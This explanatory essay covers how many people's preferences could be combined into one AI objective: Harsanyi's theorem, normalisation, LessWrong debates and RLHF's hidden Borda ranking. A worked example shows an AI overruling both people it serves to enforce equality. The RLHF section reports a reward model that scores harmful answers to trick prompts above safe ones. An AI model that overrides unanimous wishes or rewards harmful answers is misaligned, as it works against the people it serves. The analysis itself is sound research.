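# Aggregating human preferences into one AI objective, and whether it can include preferences about what future people value

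## What does it mean to give an AI one objective made from many people's preferences?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes. Elections and cost-benefit studies are examples. In the early 2000s it also became a question for AI design, because a few writers expected machines to surpass human abilities and wanted to know what goal such a machine should have. One answer is a single objective that adds up the preferences of everyone alive.

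The first writers to discuss this used the term *Friendly AI*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, and an introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), applied the term to any AI whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. The term now means a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. *Beneficial AI* is the later and broader term.

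Choosing the goal is only part of building such a system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists two other tasks: keeping the goal intact while the AI rewrites itself and, hardest of all, designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity as a side effect. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought people dwell on the choice of goal because it is the easiest part to argue about. People who debate how to combine preferences mostly treat the other two tasks as solved.

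People also care about what other people will value. A mother may care more that her son grows up honest than that he grows up rich. An AI that takes its objective from the people alive today may also go on acting for centuries, among people whose preferences were never counted and who have values of their own. Whether a sum of preferences made today can take account of all this depends on what it includes.

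### Utility functions

Suppose Maria faces three outcomes: a job abroad that she badly wants, a decent job in her home town, and no job. She can accept the job at home now, or decline it for a chance at the job abroad and risk ending up with no job. She would decline if the chance were 95 per cent and accept if it were 20 per cent. At some chance in between, say 70 per cent, she would not care either way. If we assign 0 to no job and 1 to the job abroad, the job at home gets 0.7, because she values it the same as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of 1 and a 0.3 chance of 0, which has an expected value of 0.7.

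We can use these numbers to predict choices that Maria has not yet made. If she is offered either a coin toss between the two jobs or an 80 per cent chance of the job abroad with nothing otherwise, she should take the coin toss, because it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and the other gamble is worth 0.8. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number so that an agent's choices between gambles always maximise the expected number.

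John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions has such a function. First, given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Second, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Third, if she ranks one outcome between two others, there is some probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst at which she is indifferent between that gamble and the middle outcome, as Maria was at 70 per cent. Fourth, her preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with the same third possibility in the same proportion.

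Laboratory experiments show that real people violate these conditions, especially the last one. When a reader of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* raised this point, Alex Mennen (2013) replied that he saw only one way to aggregate people's preferences, which was to model people as having consistent underlying preferences that their decisions follow imperfectly. This is a large idealisation, but much of the debate makes it because otherwise there is nothing definite to add up.

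Utility in this sense represents a person's preferences, not her happiness. Maria may expect to be lonely and overworked abroad and still want to go. She can also have preferences about things she will never experience, such as whether the river in her home town is clean after her death. Mennen also warns against reading too much into the size of the numbers, because twice the utility does not mean twice as good in any everyday sense.

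### Putting two people on one scale

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Assigning 20, 90 and 120 to Maria's outcomes would predict the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Her choices determine the numbers only up to multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding the same constant to each.

The choice of constant and scale is harmless for one person, but two people's numbers cannot be meaningfully added until they share a scale. The added constant does not matter, because it raises the total for every outcome equally. But multiplying Maria's numbers by a thousand would let her effectively decide the result, even though her preferences have not changed. A *normalisation* is a rule that puts different people's utility functions on a common scale before they are added.

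Suppose Ines and Karl jointly own a field that could be used for a meadow, a football pitch, houses or a school. Ines cares only that the land stays open. Karl wants a school, would settle for houses, and sees little point in a football pitch and none in a meadow. *Range normalisation* rescales each person's scores for the outcomes so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Variance normalisation* divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out. On the 0-to-1 scale, with the four uses treated as equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.50 for Ines and about 0.39 for Karl.

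| Use of the field | Ines (range) | Karl (range) | Sum under range | Sum under variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football pitch | 1 | 0.1 | **1.1** | 2.25 |
| School | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | **2.54** |
| Meadow | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Houses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 |

The pitch wins under range normalisation and the school wins under variance normalisation, even though the two people and their preferences are the same. The results differ because Ines rates everything as either good or bad. All her numbers are therefore at the ends of the range, which gives them a wide spread, and variance normalisation scales a wide spread down.

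Range normalisation rewards exaggeration. If Karl claims to find the pitch as worthless as the meadow, the pitch's total drops from 1.1 to 1.0, level with the school he wants. Under variance normalisation the same lie works against him, because it widens his spread and so shrinks the school's lead over the meadow from 0.54 to 0.41. But variance depends on how probable each outcome is. Somebody has to supply those probabilities, and the protection against exaggeration weakens where people disagree about them.

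Mennen grants that there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalisation. He uses that freedom to answer the "utility monster" objection to adding utilities, in which one being gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the sum would give it everything. Applying a small enough multiplier to the monster's utility function, or capping the range of everybody's function, removes its advantage. That seems right, but it also means that whoever chooses the normalisation largely decides whose wishes prevail, and the preferences themselves don't determine that choice.

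Once there is a normalisation, the combined objective has a simple form:

U(w) = a₁u₁(w) + a₂u₂(w) + … + aₙuₙ(w)

Here w is an outcome, each u is one person's normalised utility function, and each a is the weight that person receives. U is the *aggregate*, and it is *linear* because it is a weighted sum. The AI takes whichever action gives U the highest expected value. The functions can be combined in other ways. The main argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

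### World-histories and preferences about values

In the field example, w was one of four uses for a piece of land. An AI with great power affects far more than that, and for a long time, so w has to describe much more. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (Wei Dai, 2010) takes w to be a *world-history*, a complete description of how the world goes over all time. Nobody could write one down, but defining w this way ensures that it includes everything anyone might care about.

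A full description of a world-history includes what the people in it come to want. Whether people in 2100 value their privacy is a fact about 2100, just as the sea level is. Two world-histories could have equally rich, healthy and contented people in 2100 but differ in whether those people still care if their beliefs are true. Someone alive today may strongly prefer the history in which they do. A utility function over world-histories can give the two different values, while one that took only incomes and lifespans as input would have to give them the same value.

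This hypothetical person has a *preference about values*, meaning a preference about which utility function they or someone else has, now or later. Such preferences are common, and teachers and missionaries have them even about strangers. A mother who hopes for an honest son has one if she wants him to care about honesty and wouldn't be satisfied if he told the truth only when she was watching.

People also have preferences about their own preferences. In the discussion under Dai's post, one reader recalled a former heroin user who had known that he was failing out of school and wasting away, but hadn't cared as long as he had heroin. While he was addicted, he did prefer the drug. Someone who has stopped and hopes never to want it again has a preference about his own later preferences. Another reader pointed out that bookshops stock many more books on resisting temptation than on learning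 to be content with being fat or poor. He took this as a sign that people who could change their own wants would mostly change them to favour their long-term interests. This is weak evidence, since books sell for many reasons, but it does show that people spend money on managing what they want. Yudkowsky had made the general point in 2004: "We may want things we don't want to want." His example is Fred, who wants to kill an acquaintance out of hatred but also hopes to become a person who hates nobody.

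A preference about what later people value is different from a wish that they get what they want, though the two are easy to confuse. An uncle may hope that his niece has whatever career she ends up choosing. He wants her future wishes fulfilled, whatever they are, while the mother of the honest son wants certain wishes to arise in the first place. These two kinds of preference can conflict. A devout grandfather may want his descendants to have what they want, and also want them to want a religious life. If they turn out to be happy unbelievers, only his first wish is fulfilled. One participant in the discussion of Mennen's post proposed that future people should get what we would want them to get if we were perfectly wise and knew their values. That is close to the uncle's attitude, and it leaves open how those values come about.

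### How the question arose

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He did not propose simply adding up people's utility functions, but he made the wishes of the whole species central to the problem and recognized that those wishes change as people learn and grow up.

The problem of later people's values emerged from discussions of utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians hold that the right thing to do is to satisfy everyone's preferences, taken together. In May 2007, a member of Felicifa, an online forum for utilitarians, asked whether it would be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe, if the aim is only to make the two match. Dai took up the question on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on Friendly AI took place, on 15 January 2010 and applied it to a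 superintelligent AI. He argued that the objective goes wrong if it counts everyone who ever exists in a world-history, and goes wrong differently if it counts only those alive when the AI decides. The second option would let the preferences of people who happen to be alive at one arbitrary moment shape the whole future, which Dai, who was not himself a utilitarian, presumed utilitarians would not want.

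The most popular reply came from a commenter called wedrifid, who was content with that result. He observed that many people alive now have altruistic preferences that can take future people into account. If so, future people do not need to be counted separately in the sum, because the people already in it care about them. Dai did not dispute that the present generation cares. They did not settle whether that care is enough, or whether it extends to what future people will value as well as how well their lives will go.

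In a post of 5 January 2013, Mennen argued that a Friendly AI would have to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function, and that Harsanyi's theorem leaves a weighted sum as the only acceptable way to do it. A reader objected that he had assumed a fixed set of people with fixed preferences without saying so. Mennen agreed and edited the post to state the assumption. He defended it by arguing that an AI whose objective changed with the population would be inconsistent over time, and suggested drawing the AI's values from a fixed group, such as the people alive now. When asked exactly which people, he gave several answers and called them crude guesses.

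### Three questions to keep apart

The sum can represent preferences about values if one person's utility function can depend on the utility functions that others will have, and if adding the functions together preserves that dependence. These are questions of logic and mathematics, so one can answer them without judging which preferences are good.

Whether the sum *should* represent preferences about values is a moral and political question. A man might wish above all that his grandchildren share his contempt for a neighbouring people. His wish fits the definition of a preference about values as well as a mother's wish that her son be honest, and nothing in the idea of a utility function excludes it. Anyone who wants to count her wish and exclude his must justify that on moral or political grounds.

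An AI that maximises the sum might not be *beneficial*, even if the sum represents every preference it should. Much depends on how the AI raises the total. Parents who hope for honest children might get them through good schools, or through an AI that alters the children's minds. The totals in these two cases differ only to the extent that the people counted in the sum care about the method. An AI might also be beneficial without having such a sum as its goal.

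## Why would the objective have to be a weighted sum?

An AI could combine utility functions without using a weighted sum. It could multiply them, judge each outcome by whoever does worst in it, or add them and subtract a penalty for inequality. Harsanyi's theorem is meant to rule out all of these.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing for economists, and his theorem concerns a social planner rather than a machine. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short modern version in which outcomes are world-histories, so it applies directly to the aggregate U. It has three premises:

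- Individual rationality: each person's preferences between gambles meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each person has a utility function.
- Collective rationality: the preferences of the planner, or of the AI, meet the same four conditions.
- Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

It follows that

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c

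where a₁ to aₙ are fixed numbers and c is a constant that has no effect on any choice.

None of the premises mentions addition, so this is a surprising result. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A planner compares two ways of using a coin toss:

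- On heads both get the fruit they like, and on tails both get a coconut.
- On heads Ann gets her apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Bob gets his strawberry and Ann a coconut.

Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither of them minds which the planner picks. By Pareto indifference, the planner doesn't mind either. If we set the planner's utility for two coconuts at 0, this gives

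U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry)

and pleasing both people is worth exactly the sum of pleasing each alone. Everything turns on the planner not caring whether Ann and Bob win together or separately. Someone who would rather they won together, because then neither has cause for envy, already rejects a premise.

This example assumes the planner can hand out fruit in any combination. Harsanyi's 1955 proof relied on a similar assumption, which according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk he made explicit only in 1992. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) calls the 1955 proof mistaken. The assumption matters here because world-histories can't be recombined this way. No history gives Ann the 2100 she hopes for and Bob a different 2100. For an AI we need a proof that doesn't use this assumption, and we can get one from linear algebra.

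### The proof

We can write each person's utilities as a row of numbers, one for each outcome. If we list the uses of Ines and Karl's field in the order pitch, school, meadow, houses, Ines's row is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Karl's is (0.1, 1, 0, 0.5). We also add a constant row, (1, 1, 1, 1). A weighted sum plus a constant is any row we can build by multiplying each of these three rows by a number and adding the results. Mathematicians call the set of all such rows the *span* of the three.

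Hänni supposes that the AI's row U lies outside the span and derives a contradiction. If U is outside the span, some part of it, called w, is at right angles to all three rows, which means that multiplying w with any of them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.

1. Since w is at right angles to the constant row, its entries add up to 0. We can therefore add a small multiple of w to the probabilities in a gamble, and they will still add up to 1.
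2. Since w is at right angles to Ines's row and to Karl's, the new gamble gives each of them the same expected utility as the old one. Both are indifferent.
3. Since w is part of U, the AI's expected utility does change. It rises by the small multiple times the sum of w's squared entries, which is more than 0.

So the AI has a preference where nobody else has one, which violates Pareto indifference. To satisfy Pareto indifference, w must be zero, and then U lies in the span.

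For the field, w must be a multiple of (−5, 1, 5, −1). As an example of what goes wrong in practice, suppose an AI adds Ines's and Karl's utilities and subtracts the gap between them to discourage lopsided outcomes. It scores the pitch at 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and each of the other three uses at 0.

| Gamble | Pitch | School | Meadow | Houses | Ines expects | Karl expects | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
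| Even odds | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Same for both people | 5% | 29% | 45% | 21% | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Better for both people | 6% | 30% | 45% | 19% | 0.51 | 0.401 | 0.012 |

Ines and Karl both slightly prefer the last gamble to even odds. The AI chooses even odds anyway, overruling both of the people it is supposed to serve to achieve an equality that neither asked for.

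An AI that went against unanimous wishes only rarely, or only slightly, wouldn't have much more freedom. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an objective that nearly satisfies the Pareto condition is also nearly a weighted sum.

### Mennen's axioms and the sign of the weights

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* restates the theorem for a Friendly AI and replaces Pareto indifference with something harder to reject. Mennen's three axioms are that every person and the AI meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does, and that there is at least one pair of choices on which everyone has the same strict preference. Choices include gambles. A reader proposed a function that was not a weighted sum but obeyed the axioms when outcomes were certain, and Mennen replied that it violated the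 axioms once the choices included a coin toss between two outcomes.

To derive Harsanyi's from these axioms, suppose that everyone is indifferent between A and B, and that everyone prefers C to D. If we mix a tiny chance of C into A, and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too. This holds however tiny the chance is, so the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. Mixing D into A and C into B instead shows that the AI cannot strictly prefer A to B, so it must be indifferent.

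The axiom about C and D mainly guarantees that unanimity is possible. If the world contained only two people, with exactly opposite preferences, they would never agree on anything, so the AI could not go against them both. Mennen thinks real people are never that opposed, since even terrorists care a little about something besides thwarting their enemies, and this seems right.

So far nothing stops the weights from being negative. An AI that *minimised* the total of everyone's utility would still be indifferent whenever everyone else was, as Hänni points out. What rules this out is a stronger Pareto condition. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the results of the economist John Weymark (1991) on this point:

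| Condition on the AI | Weights |
|---|---|
| It is indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent | Any sign |
| It rates A at least as good as B whenever everyone does | Zero or positive |
| As above, and it prefers A if at least one person also prefers A | Positive |

Mennen's axioms guarantee that no weight is negative if nobody's utility function is a combination of the others'. In that case, there are choices that everyone favours but that matter far more to one person than to the rest, and a negative weight on that person would make the AI reject those choices.

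Weights of zero are still worrying. An AI that gave Ines a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 would make her a dictator, even though it would never choose something that everyone, including Ines, thought worse. Dictatorship is among the worst aggregates, and Mennen conceded in the thread that requiring a weighted sum does not rule out every bad one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The premises do not settle the weights or the normalisation, so whoever chooses those can't point to the theorem for support.

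Amartya Sen, another economist, raised a related complaint. The theorem takes one set of utility functions as given, so if Karl changed his mind about the school tomorrow, it would permit new weights for both him and Ines, which seems hard to call impartial. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered with a version that covers every possible set of utility functions. He added the condition that the planner's ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people attach to those two options, and proved that the weights must then stay the same whatever people want. But his version compares utility numbers across different sets of preferences, so somebody must already have fixed their scale. Equal weights require a further assumption of symmetry.

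The theorem also covers only what the AI chooses, not how it chooses. One participant in Mennen's thread imagined a parliament of delegates who bargain until they reach a decision that no alternative would improve on for all of them. Some weighted sum would pick the same option. The participant said that concluding from this that the parliament was really adding up utilities would be like concluding that every program that outputs a whole number above 1 is really multiplying primes.

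Mennen assumed a fixed population with fixed preferences. He thought the theorem would still apply without this assumption, but that people, and possibly the AI, would then have a reason to create, destroy or modify others to bias the sum.

### Is utility the same as welfare?

Harsanyi wanted to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers derived from people's choices between gambles, and that these numbers need not rise in proportion to people's well-being.

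Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, the total is about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 both times, but total utility is much higher when the well-being is split equally. Maximising total utility therefore gives priority to people who are badly off, which isn't utilitarianism. To get to utilitarianism, we would need the extra claim, which few people find obvious, that a life of middling well-being for certain is exactly as good for someone as a coin toss between twice that well-being and none.

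They reply to Sen that the theorem still matters because it shows that, if everyone's well-being counts equally, the right attitude to risk within one life also determines the right attitude to inequality between lives.

Sen's objection is weaker against an AI whose job is to satisfy preferences. Utility in this debate represents preferences, so the theorem is still relevant to what the AI should maximise. But it doesn't follow that whatever maximises the sum is best for people.

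Mennen's argument about equality has the same gap. He argues that equality is good only because people are risk-averse, and that their utility functions already include risk aversion. This accounts for a second loaf of bread mattering less to Karl than the first, but not for someone's objection to inequality as such. Her objection can still enter the sum through her own utility function, since a world-history includes who has what. Equality then counts for as much as the people in the sum care about it.

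Hänni thinks there are reasons to accept Pareto indifference only when each person's preferences concern her own welfare. If he is right, the case for applying the theorem is weakest when people care about how others live and what others value.

### Fairness and bargaining

One of Mennen's readers gave the example of six people who want a slice of pie that can't be cut. Rolling a die would be fair. But an AI that maximises expected utility can't rank the roll above all six of its possible results, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its outcomes. If all six people have equal weight and one likes pie slightly more than the others, the AI gives her the slice. The reader concluded that most sensible ways of combining preferences violate collective rationality, and that this isn't terrible. Economists had been having the same argument since Peter Diamond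 criticised Harsanyi in 1967.

One way to keep the weighted sum is to count fairness as part of the outcome. A history in which the AI rolled a die and Tom won the pie differs from one in which the AI just gave it to him, and people may prefer the first. This works only if people care about the procedure, and it won't satisfy a designer who thinks fairness matters whether or not people want it.

Mennen instead defended collective rationality, asking readers to judge a rule by its results across all the decisions it might face. His example has three outcomes and two people, x and y. A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 4 to x, and 4, 1 and 0 to y. The AI will face one choice, equally likely to be between A and B or between B and C. A *maximin* rule, which makes the worst-off person's result as good as possible, picks B in either case because the alternative leaves somebody with 0. Each person gets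 1 for certain. An AI that maximises the sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, because the total is 4 rather than 2. Each person then has an even chance of getting 4 or 0, an expected value of 2, so both would prefer this AI to the maximin one.

This argument is good when there are many decisions and they are roughly balanced. If the choice between A and B came up 90 per cent of the time, x would expect only 0.4 from the plain sum and would be better off with maximin, though an AI could still give both people more than 1 by first tossing a weighted coin to choose between two sums, one of them tilted towards x. The argument is also weaker for an AI that makes one enormous decision, such as which of several futures to bring about, because no later decision will make up for the loss.

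Dai's objection starts from a bargaining problem between two agents. One cares only that 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other cares only that 90 per cent becomes staples. If they fight for control, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so both would prefer a fair coin toss, which gives each a 50 per cent chance. But they may not get the toss if they build an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If the paperclip agent has the larger weight, the AI makes paperclips for certain, and the staple agent would have done better to fight. If the weights are equal, the AI is indifferent between tossing the coin and making paperclips outright, so maximising the sum does not commit it to the toss.

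Mennen was willing to let some agents lose out, particularly those who would rather wreck each other's plans than compromise. He expected that people who had time to reflect would not have this preference. Another participant pointed out that freeing a slave makes the slaveholder worse off, and that this is no reason to keep the slave enslaved. Dai replied that the decision isn't entirely up to the designers, because anyone with the power to shut the project down needs a reason not to, and will look for one in the details of the design.

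Participants in the thread also discussed a solution they credited to Yudkowsky, in which a coin toss decides which weighted sum the AI maximises. Both agents get their 50 per cent, and the resulting AI meets all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A critic complained that the agents themselves have to pick the odds, and that the finished AI does not embody what they jointly wanted. That's true, but it seems a minor drawback in an agreement both sides would sign. The coin toss shows that a fair bargain differs from a weighted sum, and that people may have good reason to want the bargain.

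### People who disagree about the facts

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Real people don't, so they can all prefer the same option only because their beliefs conflict. Suppose Rosa and Tom farm the same valley. Rosa wants it wet for rice, Tom wants it dry for grazing, and each is 80 per cent sure that a planned dam will make it the way they want. Each would get a utility of 1 from the outcome they want and 0 from the other. They could also divide the valley, which is worth 0.7 to each. Both prefer the dam, because 0.8 is more than 0.7, but they can't both be right about what it will do. Whatever the true chance of a wet valley, their expected utilities from the dam add up to 1, whereas those from dividing the valley add up to 1.4. An AI that weighted them equally would therefore divide the valley, even though both prefer the dam.

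Mennen thought this was harmless, because a Friendly AI could estimate the probabilities better than any of us, and the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they shared its estimates. That is surely the right answer for Rosa and Tom. A reader was less sure that it works in general, since it depends on there being one correct set of starting beliefs for everybody to share. If there isn't one, the AI has to combine people's beliefs as well as their wishes. Economists have responded by weakening the Pareto condition. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), for example, the planner may work with several sets of probabilities at once, each a weighted average of some people's beliefs.

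### Does training on human feedback produce a weighted sum?

AI companies already combine the judgements of many people when they train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate *reward model* learns to assign scores that predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Developers usually train the reward model on all of the raters' comparisons together, so its score aggregates the raters' preferences whether or not anyone intended it to.

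It is not Harsanyi's sum. Reward models mostly assume that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B), through the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, and large differences give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose three raters have utility differences for A over B of +2, +2 and −6. The sum is −2, so a utilitarian would choose B. But the raters choose A with probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.002, which average 0.59, so a reward model that learns from their pooled answers will score A higher. The strength of the third rater's preference barely affects the average, which would still round to 0.59 if her difference were −60.

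More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Three lukewarm raters who each had a difference of +0.36 would also produce an average of 0.59, and for them A really is the better choice. More generally, unless the function that links utilities to choices is a straight line, two populations can produce identical pooled comparisons and still differ in total utility (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

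Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model instead ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This is close to an eighteenth-century voting rule. In their illustration, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The omission saves the majority a little time but may deprive the others of their chance to afford college, so maximising the sum of utilities would have kept the information in.

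Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the Borda ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility if raters' disagreement follows the same random pattern for every response. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people far more than others do.

They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and trained the reward model without labels showing which was which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. When they had the model predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses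 by the low end of the range, the rate fell to 13.4 per cent with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The models date from 2023, but the mathematical result does not depend on the model used.

Training a reward model also doesn't guarantee unanimity, the condition of Harsanyi's theorem that Mennen thought it ridiculous to give up. The Borda ranking respects unanimity if there is unlimited data and a separate score for every response. But a real reward model has to generalise from a limited sample, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that a simple linear reward model can then score B above A even though every rater prefers A. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common.

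Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility this kind of training can lose. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility of the chatbot the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably raters pick the response they like more. At β = 5, raters pick a perfect response over a worthless one 99 per cent of the time, but when two responses differ in utility by 0.2, they pick the one they like more only 73 per cent of the time.

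If each person makes just one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. At β = 5 the exact bound is about 2.5, so for some populations the chatbot achieves only about 40 per cent of the average utility possible. The bound is worse when raters are more decisive (higher β), because their answers are closer to plain votes and reveal less about how strongly they feel. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. Developers usually also keep the chatbot close to the model they started from, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how they choose the pairs to compare. These are worst cases, and an ordinary group of users might lose far less.

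A different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches the minimum. It skips the reward score and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible in direct comparisons against its strongest rival, which can mean choosing at random among several responses. But the comparisons can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no utility function can describe preferences like that. So the method with the best guarantee for average utility gives up collective rationality, the premise Mennen was defending. This doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem, because his planner knows everyone's utility function and the trainer has only votes.

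The guarantee also covers only the average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to subgroups of users, and looks for methods that would give the same guarantee to many overlapping groups at once when the system knows something about who is asking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines what causes one participant or group to fare worse than another.

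Under a Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite lower than they think it deserves. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters in RLHF can do the same.

Asking better questions would recover part of the information that is lost when comparisons are pooled. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The trainer could then maximise a sum of those preferences or any other combination. Asking people to pick the best of three responses also helps, and the time they take to answer gives some information about how strongly they feel. With enough of this data, developers could build something much closer to a true sum, but it would be a sum of preferences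 between chatbot responses. Someone who compares two answers about college admissions shows which one she prefers, but almost nothing about what she hopes people will value in 2100.

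## Can a sum of today's utility functions represent preferences about tomorrow's?

Suppose developers got past the limits of pooled comparisons and knew every living person's utility function over world-histories. The weighted sum of those functions, U(w), could then represent what people today want later people to value, because a world-history includes what people in 2100 value. If Ann hopes that her descendants will value honesty, her utility function assigns higher numbers to histories in which they do. As long as her weight is above zero, this raises U(w) for those histories.

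A utility function can take facts about utility functions as input without circularity, because values enter the formula in two separate places. The functions u₁ to uₙ belong to the people counted now and stay fixed, while the values of people in 2100 are part of w and differ from one history to another. The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the same device in a draft paper on AIs that let humans change the AIs' goals. In his model, a state of the world includes an agent's present and later utility functions. The agent's present function can assign a number to any such state, even one in which a different function has replaced it.

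One technical limit is that no set of histories can include one for every way Ann's granddaughter might conceivably rank the histories in it. If only three histories were possible, for example, there would be six ways to rank them from best to worst. She has one ranking in each history, so at most three of the six could be hers. The gap grows with the number of histories and remains when there are infinitely many. This probably doesn't matter for real people, since a brain can only hold preferences that have a finite description, and histories can include those.

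### Three futures

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy are the only people counted, each with a weight of 1, and an AI can bring about any of three histories. People in 2100 are equally rich and healthy in all three histories.

- In K, later people keep the values that are common today.
- In R, they revise their values freely, and nobody today knows what they will end up valuing.
- In E, the AI engineers them to be content with whatever they have.

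Ann thinks today's values are worth keeping. Ben cares most that people make up their own minds. Cy wants later people to be content and doesn't much mind how that happens.

| History | Ann | Ben | Cy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (keep) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| R (revise) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | **2.1** |
| E (engineer) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Cy gives no history in the table a score below 0.5 because his scale also covers miserable histories outside it, whereas Ann and Ben can think of nothing worse than E.

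The AI chooses R, although only Ben puts it first. Since wealth and health are the same throughout, the choice depends only on what later people want and how they came to want it. Ben's preference is about that process, so it also covers values that nobody has thought of yet.

Ann doesn't get her first choice, but her preference is still represented, because changing it could change what the AI does. If she minded revision more and gave R only 0.2, R's total would fall to 1.8 and the AI would choose K. A preference *prevails* if the AI does what the person prefers. Only unanimous preferences prevail under every set of positive weights. Here, K would win if Ann's weight were above 1.4, and E would win if Cy's were above 3.75.

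Suppose that leaving people free to revise their values leads to R with probability p and to E otherwise. The expected total is then 2.1p + 1.0(1 − p), which is higher than the 1.9 for a guaranteed K only when p is above about 82 per cent. With a one-in-five chance of E, the AI would therefore keep today's values in place, even though it ranks R above K.

All of this assumes that Ann has a definite score for R. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) considers whether an AI could learn from human behaviour a utility function that captures everything people care about. A commenter objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so there may be no complete and consistent function to learn. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, with her memories, but agreed that even her considered goals may depend on which arguments she hears. If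 Ann would give R 0.5 after reading one book and 0.2 after reading another, the choice between R and K depends on which book she reads. That seems a serious problem for preferences about remote futures, which most people have never had to act on.

### Utility functions that leave values out

The argument fails if the functions cover only part of a world-history. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed a related restriction in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), where he let people rank whole states of society by any standard they liked, such as their income relative to others' or how equal everyone's incomes were. He distinguished a person's *tastes*, which concern her own consumption, from her *values*, which also include her views about how society should be. Markets respond only to tastes, so someone who enjoys the sight of a neighbour's well-tended lawn can't express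 that enjoyment through what she buys for herself. Arrow thought a general theory of social welfare had to cover all of a person's values, "including values about values".

His definition of a social state was narrower than this suggests. It covered goods, labour, investment and collective activities such as municipal services and putting up statues, but not what people come to want. A person could rank these states by any standard she liked, but two states that differed only in people's values would have the same description, so she could not rank one above the other. To represent her preference between them, we have to add people's values to the description.

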